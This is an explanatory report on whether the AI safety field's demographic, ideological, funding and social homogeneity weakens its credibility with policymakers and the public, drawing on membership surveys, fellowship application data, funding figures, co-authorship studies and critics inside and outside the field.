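# Whether a lack of diversity in AI safety weakens its credibility with policymakers and the public

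## What does the claim say, and what would have to be true for it to hold?

AI safety is the research and advocacy community that works to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including the loss of human control over it. Its members study how AI models behave, test new ones for dangerous abilities, and press governments to regulate the companies that build them. They are disproportionately male, white, young and highly educated, and many of them share funders, cities and friends. Critics, some of them insiders, argue that this sameness makes policymakers and the public less likely to believe the field's warnings. Others think that audiences hardly notice who is speaking, or that the field's image makes little difference compared with money and party politics.

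### The field, its origins and its demands

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use (such as cyberattacks), malfunctions, and systemic risks (such as widespread job losses). It classes loss of control as a malfunction, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way of regaining it. Many in the field worry most about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

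People disagree about what counts as AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that the term should cover any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, including work on bias and privacy. They also show that safety researchers often use it more narrowly, for catastrophic risks from future systems. Research and advocacy on present harms such as bias, surveillance and labour abuses is mostly called AI ethics, and the two communities have often been in conflict. The complaint about diversity concerns the narrower safety community. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that the boundary affects whom people regard as experts and invite into political conversations. It also affects any count of who works in the field.

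The narrower field grew up mostly outside universities. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, it began about 25 years ago with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and whose online writing drew in many of today's researchers. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom took up the subject in a 2003 paper, and in 2016 the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded a centre for it at Berkeley. Most academics stayed away, and David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says they regarded it as "very fringe". Researchers who wanted to work on it found time and money at companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI, and many talked to one another on LessWrong, a web forum for the rationalist community, which shares an interest in clear reasoning.

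Effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to do good, supplied AI safety with recruits and money. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a funder with strong EA ties, gave $30 million to OpenAI and $3.75 million to MIRI, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*. Open Philanthropy is now called Coefficient Giving, and Transformer, a publication whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, calculated that it had put more than $205 million into AI work since January 2024. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied the field's forums, forecasts, research and prize competitions. They conclude that circles interested in EA, existential risk and longtermism (the view that the far future deserves great weight today) have merged into one community with its own values and ways of producing knowledge.

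For years much of this community followed an insider strategy, seeking influence through experts, staff posts and private meetings instead of public campaigning. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* explains that the community's members feared sounding the alarm loudly would start a race towards superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than people in every domain. Their requests to governments range from modest measures (tests for dangerous abilities and reports of incidents) to drastic ones (a pause in AI development and an international treaty to enforce it). Bengio and colleagues describe practices like testing and incident reporting as still largely voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to write some of them into law.

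Public figures outside AI safety now make these demands too, so voters can hear them without hearing from anyone in the field. In September 2026 the socialist senator Bernie Sanders called for a pause, a permanent ban on superintelligence and a treaty with China. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* places Sanders at the same Washington conference as Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, who wanted a slowdown and a national regulator.

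### The four links

Put as an argument, the claim is a chain of four statements:

1. The field is homogeneous.
2. Audiences perceive that it is.
3. The perception lowers the field's credibility with them.
4. The lower credibility reduces their support for the field's proposals, or reduces policy uptake, meaning the adoption of those proposals in law, regulation or official practice.

All four have to be true together, and of the same audience. If one is false the claim fails, however solid the others are.

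Some people reject the premise that the field is homogeneous. Frazier (2024), a law professor, describes a community in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain* with members from around the world, from many disciplines, and with very different financial stakes in AI, and thinks this variety makes it harder to dismiss as insular. But Frazier counts people who merely share the concern about AI safety, including some who have never used that label. That is a much larger population than the one Ahmed and colleagues studied, so much of the disagreement is again about where to draw the field's boundary. Frazier's description also focuses on countries and professions, so it doesn't show how alike the members are in other ways.

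A lack of diversity can only put people off if they notice it. Akshyae Singh, who trains online creators to talk about AI risk, told Transformer that outside Silicon Valley and Washington the usual response to the field is "Who are you guys?" If that is right, the claim may fail for the general public, because they don't know who works in the field, and still hold for congressional staff. An audience may also assume from a few famous people that the field is more uniform than it is. The field would then lose credibility because of that impression rather than its actual makeup, and hiring different people would do little good unless the audience heard about it.

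An audience may also notice the lack of diversity and not mind, or it may mind, but the loss of credibility may change nothing. *The Persuasiveness of Source Credibility* (2004), a review of five decades of research, reports that credible sources generally persuade better, but that high credibility is a liability under some conditions. Legislators can also vote for a bill because voters want it, or against it because their party opposes it, regardless of how much they trust the witness who supports it.

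The size of the effect depends heavily on how many people in an audience know who works on AI safety, as some invented numbers show. Suppose one voter in five has any idea who works in the field, half of those dislike what they see, and the dislike lowers their support for a safety bill by ten percentage points. Support in the whole electorate then falls by 0.2 × 0.5 × 10, or one point. Among legislative staff who deal with the field every week, nine in ten might know who works in it. With the other numbers unchanged, support among staff falls by 4.5 points. Nobody has the real numbers. Even a Transformer article that urges the field to broaden its base concedes that no hard figures show that diversity would make AI regulation easier to pass, since there has been no successful attempt to learn from.

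### Homogeneity, credibility and representation

The word "homogeneous" needs a qualifier, because members of a field can resemble one another in sex, race and age (demographic homogeneity), in schooling or social background (educational or class homogeneity), in their politics, in where they live, or in who pays them and whom they know. In AI safety, the similarities in location, funding and social ties are easy to see. Transformer describes a field concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where researchers, funders and company staff are often colleagues, housemates or couples. Organisations can also be alike. In *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch*, a commentary on the field's political strategy, Leicht argues that safety organisations resemble one another far more than they resemble anything else in politics, so bad publicity for one becomes a problem for all.

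The field could become more diverse in one respect but not in others. For example, it could recruit many women and people of colour from the same three universities, using the same foundation's money. That would not address the concerns of a senator who objected to the foundation.

Source credibility is how expert and trustworthy an audience believes a speaker to be. This two-part definition dates to research at Yale in the 1950s. In *Gaining trust as well as respect in communicating to motivated audiences*, Fiske and Dupree define expertise as the ability to be accurate and trustworthiness as the motivation to be truthful. They say people decide very quickly whether a stranger is on their side, and only then whether the stranger is competent. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that people tend to rate scientists higher on competence than on warmth, the friendliness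 that makes people trust a speaker.

Credibility matters so much here because few policymakers or members of the public can check claims about AI safety for themselves. Hendriks, Kienhues and Bromme (2015) argue in *Measuring Laypeople's Trust in Experts in a Digital Age* that people who cannot judge what is true in a scientific dispute judge whom to believe instead. Legislators who deal with AI are in much the same position. Bengio and colleagues call it an "evidence dilemma" because AI changes quickly, evidence about its risks comes slowly, and both acting early and waiting can do damage.

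Hendriks and colleagues also found that people judge an expert on three counts, rather than the two the Yale researchers named. They had 237 people read a post by an invented science blogger about a drug and rate him on pairs of opposite adjectives. The ratings fell into three groups: expertise, integrity (honesty and fairness) and benevolence (concern for other people). Expertise and benevolence correlated at only 0.37, and at 0.16 after the researchers controlled for integrity, so readers who thought the blogger competent did not necessarily think he cared about other people. Most of these readers were well-educated young women, and legislators may judge differently. Still, the result suggests that the claim could be half right. A group of young men with computer science degrees may seem well qualified to talk about AI, but also seem never to have worried about a mortgage or a night shift.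 Common funding mostly raises a question about integrity.

Descriptive representation is the degree to which a body resembles, in traits such as sex or race, the people it speaks or decides for. The term comes from the political theorist Hanna Pitkin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* summarises her 1967 account, which distinguishes it from substantive representation, meaning what representatives do for people and whether it serves their interests. Theorists now also apply the idea of representation to unelected groups that speak for others, such as lobbyists and non-governmental organisations. The AI safety field is unelected too, and a group that warns of human extinction speaks, in a sense, for everybody, though it might serve people's interests very well without resembling them.

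### Arguments that are easy to confuse with this one

Many critics who say that AI safety has a diversity problem are making an argument about accuracy, that the field reaches worse conclusions as a result. People who read the same forums and depend on the same few grants may have the same blind spots, with no one among them to point these out. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) discusses Ahmed and colleagues' account of the field and warns of an epistemic monoculture, a community in which everyone thinks along the same lines. As a remedy, it proposes a code of conduct under which researchers share their work publicly and document it well enough for outsiders to challenge it.

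Transformer combines an argument about accuracy with one about credibility, saying within a few lines that the field's ideas get too little scrutiny and that some circles distrust its work. These are separate problems, because people may trust or distrust a closed group whether or not it is right. The remedies also differ. New spokespeople might win over an audience without broadening the research, while outside reviewers might improve the research without voters hearing of them. The two problems are connected, though, because a listener who thinks close-knit groups tend to go wrong has a reason to discount what they say.

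The justice argument is that people whom AI will affect should have a say in what is done about it. Singh, who grew up in India, told Transformer that without a voice, people like him have no reason to expect a solution that benefits them. He also asks how anyone else would know how he feels, which is partly the accuracy argument. Evidence about persuasion can neither support nor refute the justice argument, because if exclusion is unjust, it would still be unjust even if polls showed that nobody trusted the field any less for it.

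In the same article, Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues that the AI industry has more money and political influence than AI safety ever will, so the field needs allies with members and votes. This is a different argument, about power, and it would apply even if every legislator believed everything the field said.

### One testimony, two witnesses

Suppose a state senator chairs a hearing on a bill that would make AI companies test their largest models for dangerous abilities before release. A witness reads a short statement in favour. He is 29 and white, lives in Berkeley, has a doctorate in computer science, and works for a nonprofit that depends on a foundation linked to effective altruism. Now suppose the hearing is identical except that a different witness reads the same statement. She is a 55-year-old Black woman who grew up in the senator's district, has the same doctorate,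 and teaches at the state university.

If the claim is right, the senator is more likely to back the bill after the second hearing because three things are true. The other people she has met from AI safety were much like the young man. She has noticed this and concluded, perhaps without much thought, that such people neither know nor care how her constituents live. And her vote was open enough for that conclusion to sway it. But she may not have noticed any pattern, she may think a young man from Berkeley is the right person to ask about computers, or her party's leaders may have settled the matter the week before.

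Psychologists have run something close to this experiment. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave Yale students identical articles under different names. When students generally trusted the name, the share who moved towards the article's position exceeded the share who moved away by 23.0 percentage points. When they distrusted it, the difference was 6.6 points. The students learned the facts about equally well either way, with 84.0 and 81.5 per cent of quiz answers correct, so they had taken in the distrusted articles but were less persuaded by them. The contrasts between sources were extreme, however. An article on atomic submarines was attributed either to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom about 94 per cent of the students rated trustworthy, or to the Soviet newspaper Pravda, which about 1 per cent did. On the future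 of cinemas, the distrusted source, a gossip columnist, was slightly more persuasive than Fortune magazine. Hovland and Weiss also varied reputation, which is very different from age, race or home town.

The hypothetical hearing is flawed because the two witnesses differ in several ways at once. If the senator changed her vote, nobody could tell whether the cause was the witness's race, sex, age, address or funder, and AI safety researchers who wanted to persuade her would not know what to change.

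The hearing example also doesn't quite match the claim, because only a group can be homogeneous. A senator who distrusts the young man from Berkeley may simply distrust young men from Berkeley, and would do so even if everyone else in AI safety were different from him. To react to the field's homogeneity, she must have met or heard about several of its members and noticed that they are alike.

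## How homogeneous is the AI safety field?

Nobody keeps a register of people who work on AI safety, so the exact shares who are women, white or under 30 are unknown. The evidence comes from voluntary surveys, the application records of training programmes, and counts of grants and papers. It fairly consistently shows that the field is mostly male and has very few conservatives, but the evidence on race is more limited.

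### Surveys of members

The largest survey, the EA Survey, covers effective altruists, a group that only partly overlaps with people in AI safety. It had 2,078 respondents in 2024. Of these, 68.8 per cent were men, 26.3 per cent were women, and 75 per cent described themselves as white. Their median age was 31. About 70 per cent leaned left, 7.3 per cent were libertarian and 4.5 per cent leaned right. Of the 1,652 who named a university, about 30 per cent had attended one ranked in the top 25.

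Women are about half the population everywhere, so a 26 per cent share is low. The racial figure is harder to interpret, because about a third of the respondents live in the United States, 13.5 per cent in Britain and 32 per cent elsewhere in Europe, and a random sample of people from those places would also be mostly white.

The movement has become less white and older. The white share was 88.5 per cent in 2017, and the average age rose from 27 in 2014 to 32 in 2024. The share of men has hardly changed since 2018, when it was 67.9 per cent. Women make up a larger share of recent joiners than of early joiners, which could mean that EA now recruits more women or that women leave sooner. Small changes between surveys mean little because the pool of respondents changes too. The question about gender drew 3,245 answers in 2022 and only 1,916 in 2024. No one knows how well the respondents represent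 the movement, and people with weaker ties to it are probably less likely to respond.

A more basic problem with using the EA Survey as a stand-in for AI safety is that many effective altruists work on global health or farm animals, and plenty of people work on AI safety without belonging to EA. AE Studio, a company that does its own research on alignment (making AI systems act in accordance with human values), surveyed the two groups separately (*Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*). *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports the answers of about 125 alignment researchers. Of these, 84 per cent were men, and men outnumbered women by about nine to one. The ratio in the EA Survey is 2.6 to one, so EA figures may greatly understate the gender imbalance among technical safety researchers.

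Most of the alignment researchers were under 30. About 55 per cent called themselves progressive to some extent, and four called themselves conservative. Berg and colleagues think the lack of conservatives could cause the field the kind of trouble it has caused universities, especially as more safety work turns into policy advocacy.

AE Studio recruited nearly all these people by posting on LessWrong, and offered to donate $40 to AI safety organisations for each eligible response. A professor or civil servant who never reads LessWrong had little chance of taking part. Only about 40 per cent of the sample had been involved in the field for two years or more. If LessWrong's readers are younger and more male than other safety researchers, the survey exaggerates both traits. Nobody can correct for this, because there is no list of the whole field to check the sample against.

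A survey of the wider AI profession shows how unrepresentative a self-selected sample can be. For *Enduring Disparities in the Workplace*, Abdulsalam, Hall and colleagues (2025) asked people who work in AI about their treatment at work. They publicised the questionnaire through groups such as Women in Machine Learning and Black in AI, so they expected minorities to be over-represented. They cite estimates that women are about 22 per cent of the AI workforce, which means a representative sample would have been roughly three-quarters men. Only 239 of the 796 people who completed the survey, or 30 per cent, identified as men. This did not harm a study of how different groups experience work, but the sample would have been badly wrong as a measure of the profession's make-up. AE Studio's sample could have the opposite error and over-represent men.

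### Applicants and trainees

Application records are better evidence than a forum survey, because people apply in order to get a place and not to be counted. The best records come from MATS, a fellowship that places about 120 people per cohort with research mentors. Ryan Kidd, who answers for MATS on the EA Forum, calls it the field's largest talent pipeline and reports that 80 per cent of its pre-2025 alumni work on AI safety. The percentages below come from counts in MATS's *C6 — Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* and the totals from MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*

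| Cohort | Completed applications | Applicants with a recorded gender | Women among them | Women among those who met mentors' standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 878 | 517 | 24% | 30% (14 of 47) |
| 8.0 | 1,454 | 845 | 27% | 21% (12 of 56) |
| 9.0 | 1,296 | 700 | 29% | 31% (21 of 68) |
| 10.0 (summer 2026) | 2,210 | 1,373 | 31% | 28% (30 of 107) |

Women's share of applicants has risen with every cohort in the table. It was even lower in winter 2023–24, when 4.6 men applied for every woman, compared with 2.1 in summer 2026. The share of women among applicants who met the mentors' standard shows no such trend, but those numbers are small, and MATS had to use an approximate measure for the first two cohorts. MATS concludes that men and women fared about equally well in selection. It says it cannot tell whether its own efforts or changes in who is interested brought in more women.

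The gender figures are also incomplete, since between 38 and 46 per cent of completed applications in each cohort have no recorded gender. If men became more likely over time to leave the question blank, some of the apparent rise in women's share would not be real. The racial data are worse. The groups are small and many answers are blank, so the data do not support a conclusion either way. The education data are clearer. Only 2 per cent of applicants in cohorts 7.0 to 9.0 had not been to college.

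ARENA, a five-week course in London that teaches technical skills for safety research, has similar proportions. According to the *ARENA 8.0 Impact Report*, seven of the 26 people who finished its summer 2026 course were women, down from ten of 29 in the previous one. With groups this small, the drop could easily be chance. All 26 held a degree or were studying for one, and twelve held or were pursuing a doctorate. They varied more in nationality and profession than in level of education, coming from Europe, North America, India and Argentina, and from fields as far apart as epidemiology and particle physics.

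At MATS in winter 2023–24, there were four men for every woman among the trainees and twelve among the mentors. Legislators don't usually meet trainees, but committees do invite established researchers to testify. If the mentors are representative of the field's senior researchers, those committees will, for some years, hear from a group that is more male than the people now applying for fellowships.

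The policy side of the field may be less male than the technical side. Among 719 people who applied to two MATS programmes in 2024 and 2025 and gave their gender, AI governance was the research interest that leaned most towards women, while interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, leaned most towards men. Since governance specialists are more likely to brief policymakers, AE Studio's figure of nine men to one woman could be a poor guide to the gender balance that congressional staff see. But applicants interested in governance may not go on to work in Washington, and none of these figures covers the staff of the organisations that lobby there.

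### Compared with AI as a whole

AI safety is mostly male, like much of AI. Abdulsalam and colleagues report that women hold about 15 per cent of senior executive posts in AI, less than their share of the workforce, and that Black and Hispanic professionals remain below 10 per cent at major technology companies. According to LinkedIn data cited by WomenTech Network, women made up 26 per cent of new hires into American AI jobs in 2025 and 50 per cent into other jobs. CIO Dive, also drawing on LinkedIn, reports that the gap between AI and other work is widest in the most senior roles.

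Women made up 31 per cent of the latest MATS applicants, which looks slightly more balanced than these figures for AI hiring in general. The comparison is rough because MATS applicants are competing for fellowships and may live anywhere, while LinkedIn counted people starting jobs in the United States.

The Pew Research Center surveyed American AI experts, but too few Black and Hispanic experts responded for it to report their views separately. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Appendix B*, attribute this to the racial and ethnic makeup of the field. Pew also got too few responses to report separately on people at nonprofits and in government, where much of the AI safety field works, so its data describe AI experts in general and are weak evidence about the safety community. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, describe AI research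 as dominated by white and Asian, English-speaking men.

AI safety researchers and AI company engineers are demographically similar, which limits how much demographic homogeneity can explain about the safety field's credibility. Suppose a senator hears a safety researcher call for mandatory tests and an AI company's engineer argue against them. If the senator believes the engineer, race and sex are unlikely to be the reason, because the two witnesses will probably be similar in both. The field's demographics could still hurt its credibility when the other witness is a union leader or a pastor. So could traits that safety researchers share with each other but not with the engineer, such as dependence on one funder.

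### Money

AI safety depends heavily on Coefficient Giving for funding. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) puts its grants for technical safety research at $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives a higher 2024 figure, $168 million, because it also counts security and field-building. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* reports that Coefficient Giving's staff expected to direct around $1 billion in AI grants for 2026 from a single donor, Good Ventures, and more from dozens of others.

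Coefficient's exact share of the field's income is unknown, partly because AI companies pay for their own safety teams. Other philanthropic funders are much smaller. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also supports work on global catastrophic risks, gave about $34 million in 2025, most of it for AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. Coefficient's technical safety grants alone were more than four times as large that year.

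The acknowledgements in research papers show the same imbalance. Between 2019 and mid-2026, three leading machine-learning conferences accepted 2,328 papers that a language model classed as AI safety from their titles and abstracts. Coefficient, under its old name of Open Philanthropy, appears in the acknowledgements of 120 of them, and the next most often named philanthropic funder appears in 10. However, about three-quarters of the papers had no identifiable link to any known safety organisation or funder. Some links will have been missed, but the field's nonprofits and training programmes seem to depend on Coefficient much more than people who publish on AI safety do as a whole.

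Coefficient Giving's own *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) argues that the field has too few funders and that new ones could help build a more effective coalition. The pool has grown somewhat. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists a training organisation that began making grants in 2026 and a platform on which independent grantmakers make their own decisions. It also lists a small-grants fund that started as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, so more funders do not always mean a wider range of backgrounds.

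Coefficient has also found more donors, and money from sources other than Good Ventures more than doubled in 2025, to over $200 million across all the causes it supports. That might reassure a senator worried about a single billionaire's influence, but Coefficient's staff still advise on where much of the new money goes, so the concern that a single organisation chooses who gets funded would remain.

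### Places and careers

The field's training programmes bring newcomers to the cities where its members already live. MATS planned to hold its autumn 2026 cohort mainly in Berkeley and London, according to *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*, and ARENA teaches in a London office shared by safety organisations. ARENA's participants rated the value of being in the office at 9.4 out of 10, and many said they learned most about the field over shared meals. Effective altruists are more spread out. In the 2024 EA Survey, 6.7 per cent of respondents lived in London and 5.7 per cent in the San Francisco Bay Area, and most lived outside the major hubs.

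Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient, cites METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, as an example of how careers overlap. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies, and it has hired people from Coefficient and from 80,000 Hours, an EA careers organisation. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI and later became head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient.

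MATS has similar ties. It started as a student side project and received its first grant, of $250,000, from Coefficient in 2019. Coefficient's chief executive disclosed in the 2025 letter that his wife had joined the MATS staff. Former MATS staff have gone on to run another fellowship and manage Anthropic's outside partnerships on AI safety, according to Kidd.

None of this is evidence of misconduct. Transformer's sources mostly thought that people handled these relationships in good faith, and academics also marry one another. But several of the ties link people who might have to judge one another's work, such as those at a funder and its grantee, or at a testing organization and the company whose models it tests. An outsider can object to these ties without knowing the field's racial or sex makeup.

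Selection helps preserve these connections. ARENA advertises mainly through 80,000 Hours and established AI safety channels because it wants applicants who already know the subject. At MATS, a reference from someone at an AI safety organisation is more strongly associated with selection than any other type of reference, according to MATS (2026). Such a reference adds little to predictions of how highly mentors later rate a fellow once other parts of the application are taken into account, but the analysis still recommends showing reviewers which applicants have one. A capable applicant who knows nobody at a safety organisation starts at a disadvantage.

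Still, the tightly connected part of the field accounts for a shrinking share of published safety research. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers at the three conferences had a tie to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 of 954 did. This network publishes far more than it used to, but the number of papers from outside it has grown faster. It is unclear whether the researchers outside it will also become the people who testify and give interviews.

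### The gap between AI safety and AI ethics

AI safety researchers also rarely work with researchers in AI ethics, the closest field to theirs. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) studied co-authorship across 6,442 papers on either subject from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords to label each paper as safety, ethics or mixed, then labelled authors by their papers. Among the 4,564 authors who had written at least two, they report that 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between people from the same community.

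The 83.1 per cent figure appears to describe collaboration only among specialists in safety or ethics, and to exclude the 51 per cent of these repeat authors who had written on both. Roytburg and Miller also give separate figures for safety authors (73.5 per cent) and ethics authors (68.2 per cent), and the three percentages fit together almost exactly if the calculation leaves out that group. The separation among specialists is real, because only about half of their collaborations would have stayed within one community if they had chosen co-authors at random.

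The gap is smaller in a second test. Roytburg and Miller found that a chain of at most five collaborations linked 16.9 per cent of pairs made up of one safety author and one ethics author, against 21.5 per cent when they shuffled the labels at random. They also stress that a few authors connect the two communities, since the best-connected 1 per cent lie on 58.0 per cent of the shortest routes between them. But that share was still 52.9 per cent with shuffled labels, so most of the concentration in this network does not depend on which authors are labelled safety or ethics.

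The study leaves out blog posts, company reports and papers that never reached a conference, which include a good deal of safety work. It also measures only collaboration, and people can read and respect one another's research without writing papers together. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) describes growing efforts to map and close the divide between safety and ethics researchers. It cites Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's classification of how the two sides deal with each other, which runs from "radical confrontation" through disengagement and separate coexistence to "critical bridging". For now, many ethics researchers whom a policymaker might ask for a second opinion on AI safety have never worked with a safety specialist.

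## Who makes the argument, and which kind of homogeneity do they mean?

Some of AI safety's harshest critics work in the neighbouring field of AI ethics, whose specialists rarely write papers with AI safety specialists. Researchers concerned with poorer countries, venture capitalists who oppose regulation and people inside AI safety also call it too narrow. These critics disagree about what makes it narrow. Few say it has lost anyone's trust, and several complain that people trust it too much.

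### AI ethics scholars

Timnit Gebru is a computer scientist who says Google fired her over a paper on the dangers of ever larger language models. In *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*, Gebru (2022) describes effective altruism as overwhelmingly white and male and based mostly in Oxford and Silicon Valley. But most of the essay is about money. Gebru argues that billionaires such as Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried funded work on preventing an AI apocalypse, that researchers' priorities followed the funding, and that OpenAI, founded to build AI safely, then set off a race to build larger models. She says those models already harm marginalised people by producing hateful text, disinformation and stereotyped images.

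Gebru documents the funding in some detail. Effective altruists gave grants for recruiting on major campuses, and a safety workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, advertised $100,000 in awards for the best papers, an amount she had not seen in any discipline. The link between this funding and the race to build larger models is harder to establish, since companies also had commercial reasons to build them. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where a critic reposted the Wired essay, one commenter objected that Gebru treats safety research as serving investors' interests merely because AI investors helped pay for it.

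Gebru says the movement has gained "alarming levels of influence". She doesn't say that its make-up has lost it an audience. Six weeks earlier, MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022) had suggested that charges such as "white Western saviorism" might limit EA's influence, to the extent that they were accurate. Neither piece measured that influence. If Gebru is right about it, people with power were listening to the movement in 2022 despite its backers and its members' race and sex. She gives them reasons to trust it less but doesn't show that they do.

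In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Gebru and Torres focus on ideological rather than demographic homogeneity. The acronym covers seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They trace the values behind the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities as broad as a person's, to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They argue that the eugenicists' racism, classism and sexism remain widespread among people trying to build AGI, and that these people talk about safety to evade accountability.

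Part of their evidence is that the same people turn up in several of these movements. At an event recorded in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence*, Torres gives the example of Nick Bostrom, a founder of longtermism whose Oxford institute shared offices for years with the Centre for Effective Altruism. But shared offices are weak evidence of shared prejudices. Pirate Wires' *Robots are Racist*, a hostile reply, complains that Gebru portrays men who have spent their careers warning about AGI as obsessed with building it. That objection has some force for researchers who have never worked at an AI company, but less for those who helped to start one.

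Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues are more concerned with how newcomers to the field learn to think. In *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture* (2023), an account of their research, Ahmed notes that a growing number of people enter AI safety with no attachment to EA or longtermism but must still pass through institutions shaped by those ideas. On this view, a field could recruit people of every race and nationality and still teach them to think alike.

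Ahmed asks whether AI safety could become an epistemic monoculture that crowds out other points of view, but does not claim that it already has. The recent growth in safety papers from outside the field's main network is some evidence against a monoculture. Ahmed's complaint about audiences resembles Gebru's. Journalists treat a few companies and figures as speaking for more people than they represent, and *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes policymakers on both sides of the Atlantic turning to the AI safety community for solutions.

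### Insiders

People within the field say more plainly that it has a problem with trust. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 and asked whether the community had made any big mistakes. Eight thought it was too insular. Between them, they said it dismissed AI ethics, stayed away from academic journals and conferences, ignored the social sciences, and put off outsiders with jargon. Nine thought it relied too much on abstract theoretical arguments. None of the complaints in McLean's summary concerns members' race or sex.

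These interviews cannot show how common such views are, because McLean chose interviewees partly for their differing opinions and nobody was available from MIRI, which several of them criticised. But all 17 were at least somewhat persuaded that AI poses an existential risk, so they were not looking for reasons to dismiss the field.

Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, explains outsiders' distrust without relying on demographics. He calls the AI safety community structurally power-seeking, meaning that it tends to do things that increase its power, whatever its motives. It raises a lot of money, seeks influence in governments and companies, favors people who share its concerns for jobs and grants, recruits students, and keeps some research secret. A group might do all this whether it wanted to protect humanity or to run things, so outsiders find it "difficult to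 know how much to trust stated motivations", as Ngo put it in a remark that Transformer quotes.

Ngo thinks the AI safety community seeks power more than most advocacy groups do, partly because it concentrates on elites with similar motivations. Hiring more women would not change most of this. He thinks the wider world resists groups that seek power, even when their arguments are good, and gives attacks on billionaire philanthropy as an example. He proposes winning legitimacy by working openly and informing the public, and choosing competent people over those who merely share the community's worries. He also cautions that it is easy to overrate bad publicity, and that avoiding it often does more harm than the publicity would.

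Daniel Filan, another of the 17, compared AI to the oil industry. Filan said that if people very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, an observer might think something was going wrong. Worry about safety played some part in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, so Filan, an insider, was making much the same complaint as Gebru.

Race and sex are more prominent in Transformer's April 2026 article. It describes a protest in San Francisco against the AI race that drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white. The article blames insularity for distrust on all sides, and repeats a former Biden official's remark to Politico that Silicon Valley sees effective altruists as almost as left-wing as Senator Elizabeth Warren, while the left in Washington thinks they are "the devil". Those are objections to the movement's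 supposed politics, and a more racially mixed movement might provoke them too. Another possible explanation for the small turnout is the protesters' demand that each company promise to pause if all the others did.

Alex McCoy, the organiser from Humans First, argues for bringing in people whom AI already hurts because they will fight the hardest. Transformer's examples are graduates who cannot find work, women humiliated by deepfakes, and content moderators in Nairobi who look at traumatic material for very little pay. The article cites a 2025 survey by Seismic in which women were more than twice as concerned about AI as men. The survey suggests the field is neglecting potential supporters, but it doesn't show that their absence makes legislators doubt what the field says. One Transformer reader replied that extinction would affect everyone to the greatest possible degree, so there is no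 most-affected group to put at the centre. Another wrote that safety organisations make newcomers who doubt the "doom thinking" feel crazy or ostracised. If that experience is common, recruiting different people won't be enough to keep them.

Akshyae Singh complains that people in AI safety rarely act without firm proof that something will work. Transformer concedes that there are no hard numbers on whether diversity would help to pass regulation, but this doesn't count against Singh, because nobody has yet succeeded in making the field more diverse.

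Transformer has direct testimony from only one audience, academics. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, compared academics' attitude towards the field to the suspicion people feel when someone tries to recruit them to a religion. David Krueger has written that some of the claims on LessWrong lead established researchers to conclude that its users are very confident and know very little. The field's habit of skipping peer review makes this worse. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, defends the habit by arguing that the three months it takes to publish at a conference are like three years elsewhere. These academics object to a closed intellectual circle, and publishing in their journals might do more to win them over than changing who writes the papers. Still, the suspicion has not kept academia away from safety, which Saphra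 calls a "super, super hot topic" among students.

Some insiders think this attention to image is a mistake. In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, Alfour (2026) argues that most laypeople and policymakers have never heard of superintelligence or the risk of extinction. In Alfour's view, policy organisations care too much about being respectable because they wrongly assume that the obstacle is persuasion. If Alfour is right, the field would gain more from informing more people than from changing who delivers the message.

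### The Global South and people already harmed

Chinasa Okolo, a former fellow at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, sees the problem as geographic and cultural. Okolo (2025) argues in *A new writing series* that the main discussion of AI safety rests on Western ideas, serves institutions in rich countries, and often puts abstract future scenarios before harms that fall mostly on marginalised communities. Transformer quotes this passage to support its own argument.

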